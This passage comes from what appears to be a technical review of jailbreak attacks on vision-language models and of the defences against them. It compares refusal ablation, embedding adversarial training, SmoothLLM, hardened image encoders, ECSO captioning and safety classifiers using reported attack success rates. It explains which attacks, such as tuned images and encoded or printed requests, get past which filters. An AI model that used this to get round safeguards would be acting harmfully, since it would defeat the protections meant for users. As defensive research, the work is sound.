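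Lee and colleagues also tested how durable the new refusals were by changing the trained models' internal states as they ran. On Qwen2.5-VL, this lowered the share of safe replies to combined risks by 65 percentage points, while almost all replies remained coherent. The change also weakened refusals of openly harmful text, although they had designed it using only combined risks. A change designed using harmful text weakened both kinds of refusal too, but made the replies less coherent. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, so a user couldn't do it by uploading a picture.

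The models therefore seem to use the same mechanism to refuse openly harmful text and risks that arise from combining a picture with text, much as Li and colleagues found for text and harmful pictures. This makes it easier to remove both defences at once, but no easier to build both at once, because the mechanism can't produce a refusal if the model doesn't detect the danger. Models that detect danger in a sentence often miss it in a combination of picture and text.

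Recognizing a dangerous combination isn't sufficient for refusing it either. Lee and colleagues found several directions in the hidden states that perfectly separated dangerous combinations from harmless ones, yet removing those directions lowered the share of safe responses less than removing random directions did, so the models' refusals evidently didn't depend on them. Because activity that tracks harm can be a poor guide to what controls refusal, the tests that switched neurons off are better evidence than the scores used to select those neurons.

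### Training against altered embeddings

Adversarial training means repeatedly attacking a model and teaching it to respond safely. This takes a lot of compute for language models because every training step needs new jailbreaking text, and GCG can take hours to find a single string. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) describes a way to avoid this search by attacking the embeddings directly.

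Let E(x) be the list of token embeddings for a harmful request x. The attacker adds a small change δ to these vectors, with a limit ε on its size, to make a safe reply as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to do well even against the worst such change:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(safe reply | E(x) + δ) + L(useful reply | ordinary request) ]

The second term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the altered embeddings replace the jailbreak prompts used in ordinary adversarial training. Gradients can find these embeddings quickly because, like the pixels of an image, they can be adjusted continuously. Xhonneux and colleagues report that this reduces computation by orders of magnitude and that the resulting robustness can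 extend to attacks made of real text.

A model that responds safely to every vector within ε of E(x) will respond safely to any rewording whose embeddings fall within that distance. But a jailbreak usually changes or adds whole tokens, and their embeddings may lie much further away, so this guarantee may not cover it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, which improves on embedding attacks by adding some text attacks to the training. This suggests that training on altered embeddings alone doesn't protect against some text attacks.

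A jailbreak image also reaches the backbone as vectors that need not match any token, but these vectors may be far outside the region that this kind of training covers. The highest cosine similarity that one study found between image and token embeddings in a LLaVA-style model was 0.1. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are √(2 − 0.2) ≈ 1.34 times that length apart. If ε is a small fraction of a token embedding's length, the training never includes anything close to such an image vector. An image also adds hundreds of new positions to the sequence, while the attacks in the formula only alter the positions of the request.

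A defence that works against text attacks may not work against image attacks. To test this, researchers could connect the adversarially trained language model to a vision encoder, train only the projector so that the language model's weights don't change, and optimise new attack images against the whole system. They would need to run the same test on the language model from before adversarial training, since a new projector could by itself make image attacks more or less effective.

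Lee and colleagues tried a related defence on a multimodal model, latent adversarial training, which alters hidden states partway through the backbone instead of the embeddings. They gave it favourable conditions by training the same layers that their intervention targeted, against changes of the same size. The intervention then lowered the share of safe responses on combined risks by 22 points, compared with 65 without the defence. When they trained against weaker changes, the drop was 42 points. The protection was only partial even in the trained layers, and an attacker who tunes an image can look for changes of a kind or size that the training didn't include.

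## Which inputs are protected by filters, hardened image encoders and captioning

Developers can't always retrain the backbone, and a company that rents access to someone else's model never can. They can still change or screen inputs, check outputs and, if they run the model themselves, replace the vision encoder. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts defences by the stage at which they act. The stage helps predict which inputs a defence protects, because a defence can only respond to what passes through its stage. Typed text, for example, never passes through the vision encoder.

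### Changing the text and taking a vote

A GCG string usually stops working if a few of its characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this weakness as a defence. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the user gets one of the answers with the majority label.

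Suppose an attack fails on each altered copy with probability α, independently of the others. The chance that the vote comes out safe is

∑ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% with two copies and to below 1% with more than six.

Voting makes a safe answer less likely when an attack survives most of the changes. If a single altered copy gives a safe answer 30% of the time (α = 0.3), a vote over ten copies gives one only 15% of the time. Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences are harder to disrupt by changing letters. PAIR, one such attack, kept about half of its success on Vicuna and GPT-4.

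An image attack on a multimodal model would probably survive SmoothLLM, because every altered copy of the text would come with the same picture, and Qi and colleagues' images worked with many differently worded requests. Robey and colleagues tested only text attacks, so their results don't measure the size of this gap. Rando and colleagues' measurements showed that a perplexity filter would also miss tuned images.

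Running N copies takes N times as many model calls, and Robey and colleagues typically used up to 20 copies. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random characters can make an ordinary request unintelligible to the model, and proposes changes that preserve the request's meaning.

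JailGuard extends the idea to multimodal inputs by making altered versions of each input and flagging the input if the model's answers to them differ too much. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4o. It cut the success rate of CS-DJ, which distracts the model with extra sub-images, from 23.0% to 3.1%. The success rate of MML, which hides the request in an encoded form, barely changed, from 56.6% to 56.1%. MML's hidden request presumably survives small changes to the input, so the answers stay consistent.

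*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) applies the random changes one step later, adding noise to the embedding vectors and combining the resulting predictions. The method was designed for language models, but it could in principle also cover image-derived embeddings, since they enter the same sequence. However, noise strong enough to disrupt a tuned image might also erase detail from an ordinary photograph.

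### Hardening the image encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's vision encoder so that small changes to a picture would barely alter its output. If V₀ is the original encoder and V the new one, the training minimises, over many pictures x,

max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖V(z) − V₀(x)‖²

The inner step searches for the altered picture z that most changes the new encoder's output. Training then brings the new encoder's output for z close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered picture. Because the outputs for ordinary photographs also stay close to the original, the new encoder can be used in LLaVA without retraining the projector or backbone.

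The limit ε let attackers change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Attacks within this limit had made LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts, but every attempt failed with the hardened encoder.

That protects a user who unknowingly uploads a picture someone else has altered. A user who wants to jailbreak the model can change the picture much more, because it doesn't have to look normal. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this using Qi and colleagues' method. They tuned separate images against LLaVA with each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

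| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 24 | 15 |
| 32 | 28 | 16 |
| 64 | 36 | 23 |

At the largest change, 16 times the training limit, tuning the image added 24 successes with the original encoder and 10 with the hardened one. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that a better attack might do more damage.

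The hardened encoder can't protect the same backbone against a text jailbreak. In the formula from the first section, p(y | e, P(V(x))), only V has changed. Without a picture, V isn't used, so the probability of each answer is unchanged and a GCG string works as well as before. The hardened encoder is designed to produce nearly the same output as the original for an ordinary photograph, which is why the first row of the table hardly changes.

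A hardened image encoder also helps little when a picture is harmful because of what it shows, since the encoder is still meant to represent the picture faithfully. Nor does it fix the problem that adding even a blank image can make harmful answers more common. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used two automatic judges to score answers from six older models. Adding a blank image raised the average rate of harmful answers from 29% to 45% according to one judge, and from 23% to 40% according to the other. On average, images made with Qi and colleagues' method did not produce a higher rate of harmful answers than the blank image.

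Some tuned images transfer between models, and the hardened encoder stops those too. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then tried them on LLaVA, which uses the same CLIP encoder but a different backbone. The images cut LLaVA's caption score from about 115 to 25.5, and the hardened encoder brought it back above 100. Jailbreak images rarely transfer this well, even between models that share an encoder. This may be because damaging the features is enough to spoil a caption, whereas a jailbreak needs features that push a particular backbone towards compliance.

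The new encoder is the same size as the old one, so it adds no delay, but it loses visual detail. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on general questions about pictures and from 37.1% to 27.6% on questions about text in them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests with difficult natural images.

Later work tries to reduce this loss. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) starts from much larger encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data, then learns a linear map from their features to CLIP's. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) puts a hardened encoder into LLaVA and tests the model's captions and answers to questions under attack. Better accuracy on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean the model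 refuses more harmful requests.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) hardened CLIP's text encoder separately. This wouldn't protect LLaVA from typed jailbreaks, because LLaVA takes only the vision encoder from CLIP.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

If a picture weakens the backbone's refusals, removing the picture should restore them. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a method called ECSO. The model answers as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the model writes a caption relevant to the user's question, then answers again without the picture, using only the question, the caption and an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

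On pictures containing readable harmful words, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3%. The paper prints a starting average of 31.7%, but its per-category results average 48.1%, which also matches the gain it reports. The researchers left out five of the dataset's 13 categories because text-only language models did badly on them too. This favours ECSO because it relies on the backbone's refusals, a dependence they acknowledge as a limitation.

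In the final step, the backbone receives a caption c in place of the image-derived embeddings, so the formula becomes p(y | e, c). A tuned pattern of pixels can no longer affect the answer directly, because a sentence or two can't reproduce it. But readable words survive captioning. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the caption quotes a harmful phrase printed in the picture, and the backbone refuses it as it would a typed request. If the printed words were a text jailbreak, the caption could pass that on too.

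The picture is still in the model's input while the model gives its first answer, checks it and writes the caption, so a tuned image might affect the check or the caption. Gou and colleagues' main tests don't measure this risk because they used pictures with harmful content, or harmless photographs paired with harmful requests.

When harmful written requests came with harmless photographs, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when the researchers kept the picture beside the caption in the final step, so most of the gain must have come from the self-check, the caption and the safety instruction. Removing the picture mattered more when the picture itself contained the harmful content.

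Jia and colleagues found that ECSO helped less on GPT-4o. It cut the success rate of MML from 56.6% to 27.5%, but that of FigStep, which prints the request in the picture, only from 9.7% to 8.3%.

ECSO needs at least two model calls per request, and four if the self-check finds harm. Across five models and three tests of harmless questions, the self-check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of questions, so most users would never get an answer based on a caption. Those answers would sometimes be worse. ShareGPT4V flagged 4.2% of the questions in one test, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Since ECSO leaves the other answers unchanged, the model must have lost a correct answer on roughly one in ten of the flagged questions. With a general caption that ignored the question, the loss was about one in six. In one example, the general caption omitted the positions of two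 elephants, which the user had asked about.

### Screening requests and checking answers

A classifier can also screen the picture and text before the model receives them, or check the answer before the user sees it. An input classifier has to recognise harm in whatever form the attacker chose. An output classifier has an easier task in this respect, because a harmful answer is text whether the attack used a typed string, a tuned image or a phrase printed in an image.

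If an attack succeeds with probability a, and the output classifier catches a share r of the harmful answers, then a fraction a(1 − r) of the attempts still gets through. This formula is the same for every type of input, but r can vary with the type because different attacks tend to produce different kinds of answer.

The table gives Jia and colleagues' attack success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent. HIMRD splits a harmful request between the picture and the text. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful, does what the user asked and gives enough detail.

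| Defence | What it checks | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Request | 21.6 | 9.4 | 55.7 | 1.3 |
| QGuard | Request | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 18.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| ShieldLM | Answer | 21.1 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 7.2 |
| MLLM-Protector | Answer | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

A classifier that reads the answer has a chance to catch any attack, but Llama Guard 3, ShieldLM and MLLM-Protector differed greatly in how often they did. Llama Guard 3 stopped about 65% of the successful MML attacks but only 12% of the successful FigStep attacks. ShieldLM stopped almost none of the MML attacks, although the paper's text describes its rates as consistently low. MLLM-Protector, which rewrites answers it considers harmful, did best of the three on every attack.

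None of these four attacks uses the model's weights to tune pixels, so the case for using output classifiers against tuned images rests mainly on the argument that the model's answer is text whatever the image.

Judges can also disagree about the same text. In Weng and colleagues' tests, one judge rated 52% of the answers to FigStep prompts as harmful, and the other rated 25% as harmful. For images made with Niu and colleagues' method, the figures were 46% and 42%. FigStep asks the model to fill in a list, so some answers may have had the form of a harmful answer without much useful content.

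A stricter classifier catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 answers, it would wrongly block about 50 and catch an average of 0.95 harmful ones.

Output checks lose no visual detail, because the model still receives the original picture. But they add a delay, because the system holds back the answer until the classifier finishes.

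*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining consistency checks on the input with a review of the output. If one filter misses 40% of attacks and another misses 35%, together they would miss 14%, provided their mistakes are independent. They would miss more if both tended to miss attacks that use the same disguise. The table below can help readers choose defences that cover different inputs.

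| Defence | Position | Input types covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Text, with a judge on the answers | Typed jailbreaks that depend on exact characters | GCG on Vicuna fell from 98% to below 1% (Robey and colleagues) |
| JailGuard | Pixels and text | Attacks that small changes disrupt | On GPT-4o, CS-DJ fell from 23.0% to 3.1%, MML only from 56.6% to 56.1% (Jia and colleagues) |
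| Request classifiers | Pixels and text | Both, if the classifier recognises the harm | MML fell to 0.1% with QGuard but only to 55.7% with Llama Guard 4 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Hardened vision encoder | Between the pixels and the embeddings | Tuned images, but not text | Successes on LLaVA fell from 36 to 23 of 40 (Schlarmann and colleagues) |
| Embedding noise | Embeddings | Text, and images only in principle | Designed for language models; the case for images is an inference from its position |
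| ECSO | Answer check, then a caption in place of the image embeddings | Harmful pictures and printed words that the backbone would refuse as text; tuned pixels in principle | Harmless answers rose from 48.1% to 90.3% on pictures with readable words (Gou and colleagues) |
| Output classifiers | Finished answer | All, subject to the classifier's accuracy | With Llama Guard 3, MML fell from 56.6% to 19.9%, FigStep only from 9.7% to 8.5% (Jia and colleagues) |
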